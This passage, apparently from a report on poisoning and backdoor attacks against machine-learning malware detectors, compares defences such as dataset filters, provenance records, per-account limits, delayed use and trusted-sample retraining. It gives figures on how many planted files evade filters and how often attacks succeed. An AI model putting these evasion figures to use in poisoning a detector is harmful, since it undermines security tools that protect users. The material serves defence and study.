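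The filter in the first row also misses 30 poisoned files, which may be enough for the attack to succeed if they all have the same target. With labels from 13 engines, Bi-Iocane succeeded 82% of the time with 25 planted files per target, although its training set was about a sixth as large. If the attacker had split the 600 files among six targets, about five per target would have got past the filter. With five files per target, Bi-Iocane succeeded 56% of the time.

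The number of clean samples a filter deletes depends heavily on its design. In one of Dey and Islam's image tests, the attacker changed 1,500 labels. To find 90% of them, the well-known SPECTRE filter deleted 8,555 clean images, while the filter based on class averages deleted 69. On a harder pair of classes, the class-average filter had to delete 2,082. Catching more poisoned samples doesn't always make the attack less successful. When the attacker had adapted to the filters, one filter caught 45% of the changed labels and another caught 28%, but attack success after retraining differed by only about two points, which was within the variation between runs.

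### Records, limits and trusted files

Yang and colleagues advise protecting datasets by recording where each sample came from and treating public submissions differently from trusted collections. Defenders can do this without recognising poison from a file's features, but Yang and colleagues did not test the advice against their attack.

In a September 2026 Help Net Security article, Ankit Kumar Honey of GitHub describes how such records work in practice. His team's service monitors more than 30 million code repositories. He argues that every imported record must be traceable to the exact upstream change that produced it, and that a team must be able to undo a whole import in minutes. His examples are honest mistakes, such as a report attached to the wrong package name. Tracing records this way would also help after an attack, but the article describes one manager's experience and does not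 test the method against poisoning.

Batch reversal has few drawbacks until someone uses it, whereas a filter discards clean files every time it runs. If 600 poisoned files arrived in an import of 20,000, reverting the import would remove all 600 along with the clean files, which the company could restore after checking them. But someone has to notice the attack first, and a backdoor may show no sign until an attacker uses it. A company that trains a detector also has to retrain it, because deleting a file from the dataset doesn't undo what the model learned from it. Severi and colleagues note that security models are usually small and fairly cheap to retrain.

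Limiting how many files each source can contribute would make poisoning take more work. If a company accepted at most ten files per account, an attacker who needed 6,000 files in the training set would need 600 accounts. None of the attack studies in the results table tests such a limit. It would also depend on the platform passing on reliable information about who submitted each file.

Yang and colleagues propose a related limit on the number or weight of near-identical files. Their results suggest that reducing the copies per target from 100 to five would lower Bi-Iocane's success rate from 92% to about 56% with labels from 13 engines. The limit would do little against a clean-label backdoor, because the planted files can be quite different programs that share only the trigger.

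Waiting before using a sample gives engines time to correct a spoofed label and gives the company time to hear about an attack. Yang and colleagues say future work should test rescanning files later as a check. EMBER2024's 90-day wait was meant to reduce accidental errors. A delay doesn't correct anything in a clean-label backdoor, because the labels are already right. It also keeps the newest malware out of training.

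Lan and colleagues suggest that a company could protect genuine Android apps from false alarms by keeping a list of legitimate developers' digital signatures, since an attacker who alters an app can't sign it with the developer's key. They offer this as a possible remedy for some apps and did not test it.

Defences that use a small set of trusted samples have had mixed results in tests. Fine-pruning switches off the parts of a neural network that contribute least and retrains the rest on clean files. It left the success rate of Xin and colleagues' backdoor attack at 14.9% on one detector but 88.6% on the other.

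Severi and colleagues tried a different repair, Selective Amnesia, on a detector of malicious network traffic. This method trains the model on wrong labels until it no longer performs its task or responds to the trigger, then retrains it on trusted examples. Trusted examples equal to 1% of the training data were too few to prevent the attack. With 5%, attack success fell from about 65% to 30%, and with 10% it fell further but not to zero. For a training set of a million files, 5% is 50,000 files to check by hand, or about 4,200 hours at five minutes each.
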